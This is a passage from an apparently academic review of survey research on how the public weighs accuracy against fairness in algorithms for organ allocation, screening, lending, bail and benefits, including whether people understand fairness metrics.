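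Ubel, Baron and Asch's title calls this a framing effect, meaning that people's answers change with the description of a choice even when its substance stays the same. But respondents could be following a sensible principle, preferring a programme for everyone because it turns nobody away and spares officials from deciding whom to exclude. When both programmes exclude people, neither has that advantage, and saving more lives becomes the better reason for choosing one. If so, respondents object more to exclusion than to gaps between groups, and they might refuse to leave half the population untested but tolerate a classifier that examines everyone and is somewhat less accurate for one group.

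Other studies have tested whether people still dislike unequal health when the questions are more realistic. *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?* (Ali, Tsuchiya and Asaria, 2017) found that extreme aversion to inequality was 19 percentage points less common when the scenario was concrete instead of abstract, though the median respondent was averse to inequality in both cases. *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality* (Comerford, 2023) compared an abstract scenario with one about rationing during the Covid-19 pandemic, using 495 respondents in the United States and Britain. Levelling down, which means rejecting extra years of life because they would go to the most privileged, was less common in the pandemic scenario.

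People therefore seem willing to sacrifice some health for fairness, but less than their answers to abstract questions suggest. *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, by Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, asked American adults to divide health improvements between better-off and worse-off groups. According to a summary by ISPOR, a society for health economics, 88% would give up some total health to reduce inequality, and the median respondent valued gains for disadvantaged groups six to seven times as highly as gains for better-off groups. That multiple may be inflated for the same reason, but the survey divided people by social advantage, whereas the colon cancer question split them into two arbitrary halves. The survey is therefore closer to the gaps between groups that concern designers of algorithms.

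### Diagnosis and allocation in the same survey

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, compared the two medical tasks. They had 478 North American adults imagine themselves as the patient in two or three short stories. In some, a health professional or an AI app looked for skin cancer, an eye disease or an anxiety disorder. In others, the professional or the app decided whether the patient would get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them.

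| Outcome | Human decided | AI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Received a diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Received no diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Received the kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Did not receive it | 3.06 | 2.80 |

In diagnosis, having a human decide raised the rating by 0.3 to 0.4 points, more than the outcome did. In allocation, the outcome mattered more, and getting the kidney or ventilator raised the rating by about half a point. These effects evidently depended on the task, even though every story was medical.

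Scarcity may not be the reason, however. Formosa and colleagues treated receiving a diagnosis as the good outcome because the patients had unexplained symptoms. But learning that you have skin cancer is good news only in a limited sense, whereas missing out on a ventilator is plainly bad, so one would expect the outcome to matter less in diagnosis anyway. The stories also gave no error rates and did not compare social groups. Formosa and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that diagnosis raises questions of accuracy and allocation raises questions of fairness.

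### Fairness ratings of kidney predictions

Two studies asked the public about fairness between groups in tools that surgeons can use when offered a donated kidney. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 people online and analysed the answers of 75. The tool predicts how likely a kidney is to be accepted for a particular patient, which could help reduce the number of wasted kidneys. For ten real donors, each with ten possible recipients, participants saw the tool's predictions alongside the surgeons' decisions. They rated the tool's fairness from 1 to 7, overall and between old and young, women and men, and Black patients and others.

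The researchers assumed that each rating reflected a weighted sum of gaps,

perceived unfairness = Σ βₗ × φₗ

where φₗ is the gap between two groups on fairness measure l, and the weights βₗ add up to 1. They then searched for the weights that best reproduced the ratings.

| Fairness measure | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
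| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Three other measures received weights of 0.10 or less. Demographic parity seems to have done worse here than in Srivastava and colleagues' cancer scenario, where nothing was scarce. If scarcity leads people to compare what each group gets, demographic parity should have done well, since it concerns only those shares.

The weights are weak evidence, though. The tool was about equally accurate for the groups compared, and participants thought it reasonably fair. A participant who gave high ratings out of general goodwill could therefore look like someone who cared about equal accuracy. The estimation also did not converge properly when the researchers started it from equal weights. "Accurate" meant agreeing with the surgeon, so any bias in surgeons' decisions would have counted as correct. Participants rated only one tool, so they never had to give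 up accuracy for fairness.

Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, report ratings of another tool, apparently from the same 85 recruits. American surgeons have used this one since January 2023. It predicts how long a patient would wait for another good kidney and how likely the patient is to die first. The researchers compared three ideas of fairness:

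- Independence: the predictions look alike for both groups, much as in demographic parity.
- Separation: the predictions look alike among patients for whom surgeons made the same decision.
- Sufficiency: patients with the same predictions are equally likely to get the surgeon's approval, whatever their group.

For race, the estimated weights were 0.14 for independence, 0.44 for separation and 0.42 for sufficiency. For gender, the three weights were much closer together. Participants seem to have accepted that predictions could differ between racial groups if the predictions matched the surgeons' decisions. According to the fitted model, people found the tool completely fair by gender and race but completely unfair by age. Telukunta and colleagues reply that age strongly predicts survival and that using it is clinically justified. This survey also did not ask participants to choose between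 accuracy and fairness.

### Choosing what a heart transplant system should achieve

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, had 26 people choose between results that a national heart transplant system might achieve. Each person compared about 40 pairs. In one pair, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 0.7 more years of life from each donated heart, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities would receive a transplant. The respondents came from academic communities, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

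The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to six outcomes. On average, people gave a weight of 0.37 to life years gained per heart, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and 0.12 to the share of all patients who got a transplant within a year. They gave only 0.09 to the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities, about the same as the 0.10 they gave to the rate for patients whose blood type or antibodies make a match difficult. The distance the heart travelled had the lowest weight, 0.04.

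These respondents gave health gained much more weight than fairness, even though donor hearts are very scarce. However, each weight applies to an outcome rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a different original range would have produced a different weight. The score also measured fairness by transplant rates for disadvantaged patients, not by the gap between their rates and everyone else's, so it could not reflect a preference for equal rates.

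Giving fairness a small weight can change who gets a heart. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated several policies with American data from 2019. Giving each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain produced 10.21 life years per heart, and 60.8% of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant. A policy based on the respondents' weights produced 10.10 life years per heart and raised that share to 66.2%. It reduced the life years gained by about 1%, a loss that even people who give fairness little weight might accept.

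### Urgency, survival and behaviour in liver allocation

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 172 adults in Britain. Most (69.2%) found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally. When respondents divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, accuracy received the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy.

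Respondents therefore rated accuracy as most important even for a scarce organ. But they were rating general qualities, and did not have to accept less of one to get more of another. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also point out that accuracy may mean either predicting survival correctly or applying the agreed rules correctly. Someone who wants the rules applied correctly is asking for consistent treatment as much as for good predictions.

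The same people considered 13 facts that might affect a patient's priority. Most would favour patients who were in more urgent need, more likely to survive, younger or likely to gain more years of life. Most thought gender and social disadvantage were irrelevant. Their answers hardly changed when a committee made the decision instead of an AI.

People may object to using a prediction even when it would save more lives. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same survey. Respondents read about two patients who needed a liver when only one was available. An AI that was right 90% of the time predicted that one patient was twice as likely as the other to lose the organ within six months. If the cause was that patient's immune system, 91.9% of respondents agreed that the other patient should have priority, compared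 with 69.8% if the cause was that the patient would probably not take the necessary medication. The stated accuracy and the expected benefit were the same in both cases. Respondents may have doubted that anyone could predict behaviour so well, or they may have disliked penalising a patient for something that had not yet happened.

People spread a screening budget across the whole population but send hearts and livers where they will do the most good, a difference that scarcity alone cannot explain. One likely reason is that officials can stretch a budget by buying a weaker test, whereas these surveys rarely offer the option of dividing a liver. People will give up some health to avoid leaving anyone out when everyone can have something, but they turn to urgency and expected survival when most patients must go without and equal shares are impossible. The samples are too small and the questions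 too different to confirm this explanation. The same distinction could apply to social benefits, because an agency can cut every payment slightly but cannot divide a single flat between two families.

Some of the judgements seem specific to health. Urgency matters because a patient may die before the next organ arrives, and survival matters because a failed transplant wastes an organ that could have saved someone else. People also appear reluctant to decide who lives by social merit. Past contributions counted when people set unemployment benefits, but only 21.2% of the British respondents would let a patient's predicted contribution to society affect priority for a liver. That reluctance is weaker when people choose between individuals than when they state principles. In Hannan and colleagues' study, a criminal record counted against candidates for both Covid treatment and housing.

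## Studies that ask the same question about several domains

Most surveys on accuracy and fairness cover only one domain and use measures specific to it. Researchers counted lives when they asked about cancer tests, applicants when they asked about food assistance, and weeks of waiting when they asked about Universal Credit. If people seem to care more about fairness in one survey than in another, the difference may come from the domain, the wording, the size of the numbers, the sample or the options offered.

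To isolate the effect of the domain, researchers must ask the same question about each one, in the same form and with the same range of numbers. The question must also suit the kind of difference they are looking for. If they offer the same pair of systems in each domain, they can detect a change in overall support for the fairer system, but not a change in the rate at which people trade accuracy for fairness or in the fairness measure people apply.

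### Overall support for the fairer system

Mourali and colleagues asked the same people to choose between an equal impact algorithm and a more accurate equal treatment algorithm in healthcare, insurance and lending. Across 23,700 choices, participants preferred the equal impact algorithm in 51.9% of healthcare cases, 53.9% of insurance cases and 54.8% of lending cases.

Support was lowest in healthcare, as the popular claim suggests, but the differences between domains were very small, though statistically significant. Increasing the accuracy loss from 10 points to 20 cut support by 17 percentage points, while switching from healthcare to lending raised it by 3, about as much as reducing the accuracy loss by 2 points would.

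Support for equal impact varied far more by political party than between lending and healthcare. The estimated chance of choosing it was 66% for Democrats, 54% for Independents and 33% for Republicans. Women chose it more often than men (62% against 49%), and Black participants more often than white ones (66% against 54%). These differences make it risky to compare separate surveys. If one sample had 10 percentage points more Democrats and 10 fewer Republicans than another, its support for equal impact would be about 3 points higher, which is as large as the difference between the two domains.

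Mourali and colleagues also tested two explanations for a domain effect and found little support for either. Support for equal impact rose by 3 points when a refusal had severe consequences, though it should have fallen if higher stakes explained the effect. Scarcity should have raised support but changed it by only 0.2 points, well within the range of chance.

The result on stakes seems to clash with the survey by Srivastava and colleagues, in which people gave accuracy more weight for cancer than for flu. But the two surveys described harm differently. Mourali and colleagues told participants how badly a refusal would hurt, for instance that people denied a loan often faced eviction. Equal impact also seemed to help the group that suffered more mistakes. In the cancer survey, the perfectly equal algorithm was worse for both women and men than either alternative. High stakes may make people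 more likely to favour a fairer system if it seems to help someone, and less likely if it plainly doesn't.

This experiment could understate the effect of the domain for two reasons. Each participant answered questions about all three domains in the same format, and may have settled on one rule and applied it throughout. Every case also specified how plentiful the service was and what happened to people who were refused it, so the healthcare cases seem to have concerned access to a service rather than diagnosis, such as judging whether a mole is cancerous.

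In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, each participant considered only one domain, so nobody could carry a rule from one to another. The domains were prison sentences, health insurance premiums, mortgage rates and hiring. A majority put accuracy ahead of fairness in all four:

| Decision | Chose accuracy over fairness |
|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 80% |
| Health insurance premium | 78% |
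| Mortgage interest rate | 75% |
| Hiring | 68% |

The differences between domains were not statistically significant. But only about half of the 777 participants answered this question, so each percentage is based on roughly 100 people, and the test could have missed a real difference of 12 points between prison and hiring.

These majorities are much larger than any that Mourali and colleagues found for accuracy in a whole domain, probably because of the survey's wording. "Bias" in this survey meant favouring brunettes, who are not really a disadvantaged group, and participants could remove the favouritism completely only by accepting "highly incorrect" results. Some also reasoned that favouring one group did little harm to everyone else. Participants might have answered differently if the system had wrongly refused women or ethnic minorities.

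The same participants' answers did differ between domains when the choice was between fairness and privacy. In hiring, 76% preferred a fair system even if staff could discover whose sensitive information had been used to train it, compared with only 40% for mortgages. The survey could therefore detect some differences between domains. This comparison is also flawed, because the sensitive information was a criminal record in hiring and membership of a minority in mortgages. Many participants thought an employer should know about a criminal record anyway.

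The domain also affected whether people wanted automation. In hiring, 76% found human decisions acceptable and 44% found automated decisions acceptable. For health insurance, the figures were 49% and 48%. People who say that context matters for public attitudes to algorithms may mean this kind of difference, which could arise even if people weighed accuracy and fairness the same way in every domain.

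### The exchange rate

Mourali and colleagues varied both the accuracy lost and the size of the gap, so their data can show how people weighed one against the other. The table shows support for equal impact in that experiment and in the follow-up on loans, in which 594 people saw counts of applicants.

| Accuracy lost | Three domains | Loans only, with counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not tested | 83% |
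| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | excluded |

The researchers left out the last loan result because of a misprint that put one group's rate of wrongful refusal at 917%.

The break-even loss is the point at which half the choices go to each algorithm. If support falls in a straight line between neighbouring rows, the break-even losses are

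three domains: 10 + (56 − 50) / (56 − 39) × 10 ≈ 13.5 points

loans only: 5 + (68 − 50) / (68 − 38) × 5 = 8 points.

People accepted much less inaccuracy when they could see what the numbers meant. There is also another reason to put little trust in the first figure. In one of the original cases, the equal treatment algorithm was 90% accurate, women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men", and the equal impact algorithm was 80% accurate. If women and men are equally numerous and the gap is 20 percentage points, equal treatment is right for 100% of men and 80% of women. Equal impact is right for 80% of both, so it lowers accuracy for men by 20 percentage points without raising it for women.

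If the two groups are the same size, closing the gap helps the worse-off group only when the loss of accuracy is less than half the gap. The experiment combined losses of 5, 10 and 20 points with gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points. Only one of the nine combinations meets this condition, and in six of them equal impact is worse for both groups. If "20% more likely" means a relative increase, the gaps are smaller and equal impact is always worse for both. Few participants can have worked this out. Many probably assumed that an algorithm with "equal impact" in its name would help the worse-off group.

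The follow-up avoided this problem. With the largest gap, equal treatment wrongly refused 25 of every 100 qualified women and 5 of every 100 qualified men, while equal impact wrongly refused 15 of each, so women clearly gained. If equal numbers of women and men were qualified, the total number of wrongful refusals stayed the same, so the lost accuracy must have come from lending to people who would not repay. Those loans would lose the bank money, whereas lower accuracy in cancer screening would harm patients, so the 8-point figure does not automatically apply to a diagnostic tool.

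A break-even loss reflects both how much people value narrowing the gap and any fixed preference for the fairer algorithm, and we can roughly separate the two. In the three-domain experiment, widening the gap from 5 to 20 points raised support for equal impact by 14 percentage points, and increasing the accuracy loss from 5 to 20 points lowered it by 25. Each point of gap closed therefore offset about 14/25, or 0.56, of a point of accuracy loss. At that rate, closing the average gap of 11.7 points would justify losing about 6.5 points of accuracy, but people accepted a loss of 13.5. The other 7 points seem to reflect a fixed preference for the fairer algorithm, regardless of how much it narrowed the gap.

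The same calculation for the follow-up gives an exchange rate of about 0.46 and a fixed liking worth about 3 points of accuracy. Clearer numbers barely changed the exchange rate but removed more than half of the fixed liking. People who read "equal impact" without a concrete picture seem to have approved of the idea in general.

Mourali and colleagues found no feature whose effect differed significantly between healthcare, insurance and lending. These features included the accuracy loss and the gap, so there is no sign that the exchange rate between them changed with the domain. It may still have differed, because the sample was large enough to detect moderate effects within each domain, but a difference between two such effects is harder to detect.

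Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, provide a second test, with about 9,000 Americans. Each participant considered either bail decisions, about whether to release defendants before trial, or bank loans. They saw ten pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, and chose one from each pair. The decision-makers' profiles varied in how often released defendants committed crimes or borrowers defaulted, and in how often each decision-maker wrongly jailed, or wrongly refused loans to, white people and members of minorities. The profiles did not display the gap between the two groups, but participants could work it out, and the instructions explained why it mattered.

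The table shows how many percentage points a one-point increase in each figure took off the chance of being chosen.

| Figure | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| White people wrongly jailed or refused | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Minorities wrongly jailed or refused | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every figure, including the gap, mattered about four times as much for loans as for bail, but the proportions hardly changed. The larger number in the bottom row therefore doesn't by itself show that people care more about fairness in lending. A point on the crime rate counted 5.5 times as much as a point on the gap for bail, and a point on the default rate counted 5.4 times as much for loans. The bail ratio is rough, since rounding leaves it anywhere between about 4 and 8.

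Bansak and Paulson conclude that fairness was the public's lowest priority in both settings. Participants in the bail scenario valued erasing a 20-point gap only as much as cutting both groups' error rates by 3 points. Each point of the gap was therefore worth about 0.15 points of error, far below the roughly 0.5 in Mourali and colleagues' experiment. Mourali and colleagues stated the size of the disadvantage and named one algorithm after its equal impact, which must have drawn attention to the gap.

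Participants also cared more about who suffered the mistakes than the bottom row suggests. Suppose the decision-maker wrongly jails minorities more often than white people. Reducing the minority rate by one point also narrows the gap by one point, so it adds 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 percentage points of support. Reducing the white rate by one point widens the gap, so it adds only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Participants therefore gave the reduction for minorities 2.5 times the weight of the same reduction for white people. For loans, the figures are 4.4 and 1.8, a ratio of 2.4. Participants cared a good deal about the group that was doing worse, though little about equality as such, and this was true to almost the same extent in both domains.

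Public courts decide bail while private companies decide loans, and jail is a harsher outcome than a refused loan. If the exchange rate were very sensitive to the domain, it would probably have differed between these two. Neither is medical, though, so people could still have a special attitude to medicine.

### Which kind of fairness people choose

Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested one reason why people might favour different fairness measures in different domains. They expected people to want the most harmful kind of mistake to be equally common in each group. If so, the measure people prefer should change when a different kind of mistake becomes the most harmful.

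Researchers assigned 213 Americans to one of three uses of an algorithm: predicting which patients will need intensive care, recognising the faces of staff who may operate medical devices, or detecting fraudulent rent payments. In one version of the intensive care task, a model with equal false discovery rates flagged 41% of white and 65% of non-white patients, and 35% of its flags were wrong in each group. A model with demographic parity flagged 53% of each group, but 24% of its flags were wrong for white patients and 45% for non-white patients. Participants chose between the two models, then compared their choice with a third, whose negative predictions were wrong equally often in each group.

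Participants worried more about false negatives in intensive care and about false positives in face recognition. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated the harm to a patient of missing out on intensive care at 1.89, and the harm of being sent there needlessly at 1.06. For face recognition, they rated the harm of letting in an unauthorised person at 1.74, and that of locking out a member of staff at 1.09.

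Participants' preferences between equal false discovery rates and demographic parity did not differ significantly across the three settings (p = 0.083) and had almost no correlation with the risks they perceived. Apparently, people can think one mistake is worse than another without wanting to equalise the worse one between groups.

There were differences within some subgroups. White participants, and people who thought an algorithm would put them at an advantage, leaned more towards equal false discovery rates for intensive care and more towards demographic parity for rent fraud, as one would expect if people care about correct answers in medicine and equal shares elsewhere. But Haider and colleagues ran 21 tests, making three comparisons in the full sample and in each of six subgroups. Four were significant, and about one would be by chance. Only the result for people who expected an advantage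 (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The experiment also provides little evidence about medicine as a domain, since two of the three settings were in hospitals. Nor could it detect a change in how much accuracy people would give up for fairness, because participants never had to make that trade-off.

In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021), working with James Wright, surveyed 2,157 online workers about which facts a system may fairly use in six domains: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. In the main surveys, each person judged the facts for one domain. Those given the hospital scenario rated how fair it was to use facts such as a patient's age, race or number of emergency discharges to decide who gets extra care. In the unemployment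 scenario, the facts included a person's age, skills, disability and initiative.

Participants also judged eight properties of each fact, such as whether it was relevant, private, under the person's control or likely to trap people in a cycle of disadvantage. Albach trained a statistical model to predict from these answers whether a participant would call it fair to use a fact. A model trained in one domain predicted correctly about 80% of the time in the others. People disagreed widely about which facts were fair to use, but those who called a fact fair seemed to have similar reasons whether the decision was about hospital care or unemployment aid.

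Of these properties, relevance alone usually predicted fairness ratings better than the other seven together. When Albach replaced the question about relevance with one about whether using the fact would make decisions more accurate, the answer was again the best predictor in most cases. Many people therefore seem to think that a decision is fair partly when it is based on information that helps to get it right, much as Leventhal's rules for fair procedures suggest. The ratings cannot prove that beliefs about accuracy cause judgements of fairness, because someone's dislike of the use of race may lead her to deny that it improves accuracy.

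In the hospital domain, however, accuracy and relevance were no longer the best predictors when Albach left out white respondents. In one version of the survey, the best single predictor became whether the fact could cause the outcome, such as a return to hospital. A similar exception appeared in insurance when Albach left out men. Combining all respondents can hide such differences, although smaller samples also make them less certain.

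Albach compared people's reasons across domains and found that they mostly stayed the same. The study could not measure how large a gap between groups people would tolerate, because participants judged the information used in a decision and never saw how often the results were wrong for each group.

### Transparency and explanation

Some of the clearest comparisons between medicine and other domains set accuracy against transparency instead of fairness. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, asked 2,661 Germans about an algorithm that predicts either burglaries or skin cancer. Each person made ten choices between two algorithms, with the option of having neither. The algorithms varied in four ways:

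- the share of burglaries or cancers they caught;
- who could inspect how they worked;
- whether the people affected had a say in the design;
- the annual cost to each household, from 6 to 18 euros.

Real burglary predictions catch about 5% to 10% of cases, while skin cancer algorithms can catch about 90%. The researchers thought these figures could distort the comparison, so in each domain they showed some participants algorithms that caught 5%, 10% or 15% of cases, and others algorithms that caught 85%, 90% or 95%.

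People who saw the low figures valued making an algorithm transparent about as much as catching another 4% of cases. Those who saw the high figures valued it as much as catching more than 6%. Within each range, the results for policing and skin cancer were very similar. If the researchers had used only realistic numbers, people would have seemed to value transparency about 50% more in medicine than in policing, but only because the numbers differed.

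These results are evidence against the idea that people place a special value on performance in medicine. They bear only indirectly on fairness between groups. Participants read in the instructions that a lack of transparency could hide biases, such as an algorithm working less well in some districts, so some may have chosen transparency to protect against unfairness. But they never saw a gap between groups. They also did not see how many false alarms an algorithm raised, which matters because an algorithm can catch every case by flagging everyone.

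In *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) used the same survey to examine general support for these algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.62 for policing and 0.66 for skin cancer, a small but statistically significant difference. People supported an algorithm more if they trusted the institutions responsible for it and cared about the problem it addressed.

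Trust could explain only part of the difference between the domains. Respondents trusted health institutions slightly more than the police and other state institutions, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Wenzelburger and colleagues' models, a difference in trust of that size is associated with about 0.01 more support, which is a quarter of the difference in support between policing and skin cancer. These are correlations, so trust may not be the cause of even that quarter.

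The domains differed in one respect. People who wanted more transparency from public institutions were less supportive of predictive policing, but no less supportive of skin cancer prediction. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people may see policing as a greater intrusion on their liberty. An unemployment office that can stop a household's income may raise some of the same worries, though the survey did not test this.

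The effect of performance depended strongly on how the researchers asked. When participants compared two algorithms side by side, the share of cases caught mattered more than any other feature. When they gave their general view of such algorithms, those who had seen algorithms catching around 90% of cases were only about 0.03 more supportive than those who had seen algorithms catching around 10%. Most people can't tell whether a detection rate is good until they see an alternative. Surveys that show two accuracy figures side by side may therefore make accuracy look more important than it is when people first hear about a system.

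Two British citizens' juries provide the best evidence for treating healthcare as special. Their 36 jurors put accuracy above explainability in healthcare but not in the other domains they considered, according to results published in 2021. However, the jurors listened to the same experts and to one another, so their opinions were not independent and should be counted as closer to two observations than to 36.

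The German results don't necessarily contradict the juries' verdicts. The German survey was mostly about who could check the algorithm, whereas an explanation tells someone why a particular decision was made. Doctors can often treat a correctly diagnosed patient even if nobody can explain how the algorithm reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant may want an explanation to contest the decision or do better next time.

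Nussberger and colleagues (2022) varied stakes and scarcity instead of only naming a domain. People said that explanations mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose, they favoured accuracy over explanation in those same conditions. Importance ratings and forced choices can therefore give opposite results, even from the same people.

Neither the juries nor Nussberger and colleagues asked about fairness between groups. An explanation might help someone discover discrimination, but a system can explain every decision and still make more mistakes for one group. A preference for accuracy over explanation in medicine is therefore not evidence that people would accept a wider gap in error rates between groups there.

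### Medicine compared directly with benefits

Albach's surveys covered both hospital resources and unemployment aid, which makes them the closest of these comparisons to the popular claim. Respondents reasoned similarly in both domains, but the surveys did not measure any trade-off between accuracy and a gap between groups. Hannan and colleagues also compared medical and social services, but their study did not involve an algorithm. Dong and colleagues studied only benefits.

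Lending and insurance are imperfect substitutes for benefits, because a bank can refuse a customer for commercial reasons. People might object more strongly to a gap in wrongful refusals of benefits than to one in loan decisions. Mourali and colleagues found a small effect of domain, which makes a large contrast between medicine and benefits less likely but does not rule it out.

| Source | Domains | What people weighed or judged | Sample | Effect of domain |
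|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mourali and colleagues | Healthcare, insurance, lending | Accuracy against a group gap | 1,975 | Support for equal impact 3 points lower in healthcare than in lending; no detectable change in the exchange rate |
| *People can change, and patterns can be broken* | Prison, health insurance, mortgages, hiring | Accuracy against favouritism, in words | 777, about half on this question | Not significant |
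| Bansak and Paulson | Bail, loans | Crime or default, wrongful decisions and a group gap | About 9,000 | Almost the same relative weights |
| Haider and colleagues | Intensive care, face recognition, rent fraud | One fairness measure against another | 213 | Not significant overall; differences in some subgroups |
| Albach | Bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans, unemployment aid | Which facts are fair to use | 2,157 | Similar reasons in all six, with exceptions among some groups |
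| König and colleagues | Policing, skin cancer | Cases caught against transparency, involvement and cost | 2,661 | Very small |
| Wenzelburger and colleagues | Policing, skin cancer | General support for the algorithm | The same 2,661 | Support 0.04 higher for skin cancer, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| British citizens' juries | Healthcare and other fields | Accuracy against explanation | 36 | Accuracy ahead only in healthcare |

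## Whether public judgements should decide how a system is evaluated

Suppose a survey did find that people want accuracy first in cancer diagnosis and fairness first in benefits. Anyone who concludes that hospitals and welfare agencies should therefore evaluate their systems differently is relying on four premises:

1. People's judgements about accuracy and fairness differ between domains.
2. Surveys measure these judgements well.
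3. The judgements have authority over how developers and agencies design their systems.
4. Given that authority, each domain should use the standard that its public prefers.

Researchers seldom state the whole argument, but they often give part of it as their reason for running a survey. Saxena and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, hoped to help developers align algorithms with the general public's principles of fairness. Tong and colleagues write that fairness definitions "ultimately seek to capture societal beliefs of fairness".

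The comparisons between domains give the first premise little support. The other premises still matter, because an agency that surveys the public about a single system has to decide what to do with the answers.

### Whether people understand the measures

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, presented fairness measures as rules for a manager to follow. Under demographic parity, for example, women's share of job offers had to match their share of applicants. Participants then answered nine questions, such as whether the rule would always let the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It would not.)

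In one study, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 right. In a second, 349 people each saw one of four rules, and the average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that worked badly. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so guessing alone would give a score of around 40%.

Participants found equal false negative rates hardest to understand, scoring 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity. This is worrying because missed cancers and wrongful refusals are both false negatives. Saha and colleagues think this was partly because of the hiring scenario, since several participants could not see why a manager would reject qualified applicants. A missed cancer may be easier to understand, but the measure's difficulty might still help explain why none of Srivastava and colleagues' participants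 seemed to follow it in the cancer scenario.

People who understood a rule less well objected to it less. The correlation was weak in the second study, but in the first, participants who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed averaged 5.5. Some of the survey support for a measure may therefore come from people who have misunderstood it.

A more recent test produced even lower scores. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard that shows four fairness measures for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They tried it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers, whose median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before using it and 43.2% afterwards. Most questions required written answers, which made correct guesses less likely.

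Even so, 42 of the 70 people correctly named the group that the system treated worst. Those who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to get this right, but those who understood the measures better were not. The dashboard made the worst scores easy to find, and people could read them off without knowing what they meant.

Participants' confidence correlated only weakly with their scores on the test of understanding (0.26), and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). Even specialists can make mistakes about these measures. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio as the rate at which a group receives suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group, so a ratio near 1 means equality. But later they cite the belief that a high ratio indicates a fair algorithm as an example of a misunderstanding.

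According to *I think this is fair* (2025), many researchers avoid the problem by not explaining the measures. They show people outcomes and infer which measure fits the choices people make. But they can only infer measures they have already thought of. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) points out this limit and cites earlier findings that people outside the field often care about how a system treats individuals, or want measures of their own. A person who mainly wants similar applicants to get similar decisions cannot express this in a survey about gaps between groups.

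### How the question shapes the answer

*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) tests whether guidance changes which measure of fairness people choose. In a Zurich laboratory in March 2024, 109 students with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics considered an employment agency that used predictions to allocate places on a job-coaching programme. They saw how often the predictions were right and wrong for Black and white job seekers, then chose a measure for judging whether the agency had been fair.

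About half the students, selected at random, chose directly from a list of four measures. The others first answered two questions about consequences and deservingness:

- Who benefits: everyone who gets a place, only people who get a place and then find a job, or everyone whose prospects the agency predicts correctly?
- Should the comparison between groups cover all job seekers, or only those whom coaching would get into work? The researchers suggested a reason for the narrower comparison, which was that money spent on people who stay unemployed is wasted.

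The answers determined the measure. The counts below follow from the choices that the researchers report.

| Measure compared between groups | Chose from a list (54 students) | Answered the questions first (55 students) | Expected if answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 (35%) | 6 (11%) | 17% |
| Share of all job seekers given a place (demographic parity) | 14 (26%) | 8 (15%) | 17% |
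| Share given a place, among those whom coaching would get into work | 17 (31%) | 31 (56%) | 50% |
| Share of all job seekers who got a place and found work | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) | 17% |

The questions clearly changed the result, but perhaps without making anyone think harder. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to the third measure in the table, so half of the students would have reached it by answering at random. Their choices did not differ significantly from random ones (p = 0.64). Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last measure's increase from 4 students to 10 and report a z-score of 3.28, but that increase gives a z-score of only about 1.7, which is too low to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

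Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on surveys. If the questions made the students reflect, surveys without such questions record first impressions. If the arrangement of the options produced the result, survey designers can largely decide which measure people prefer. Kandul and colleagues warn that people could use such guidance to manipulate opinion.

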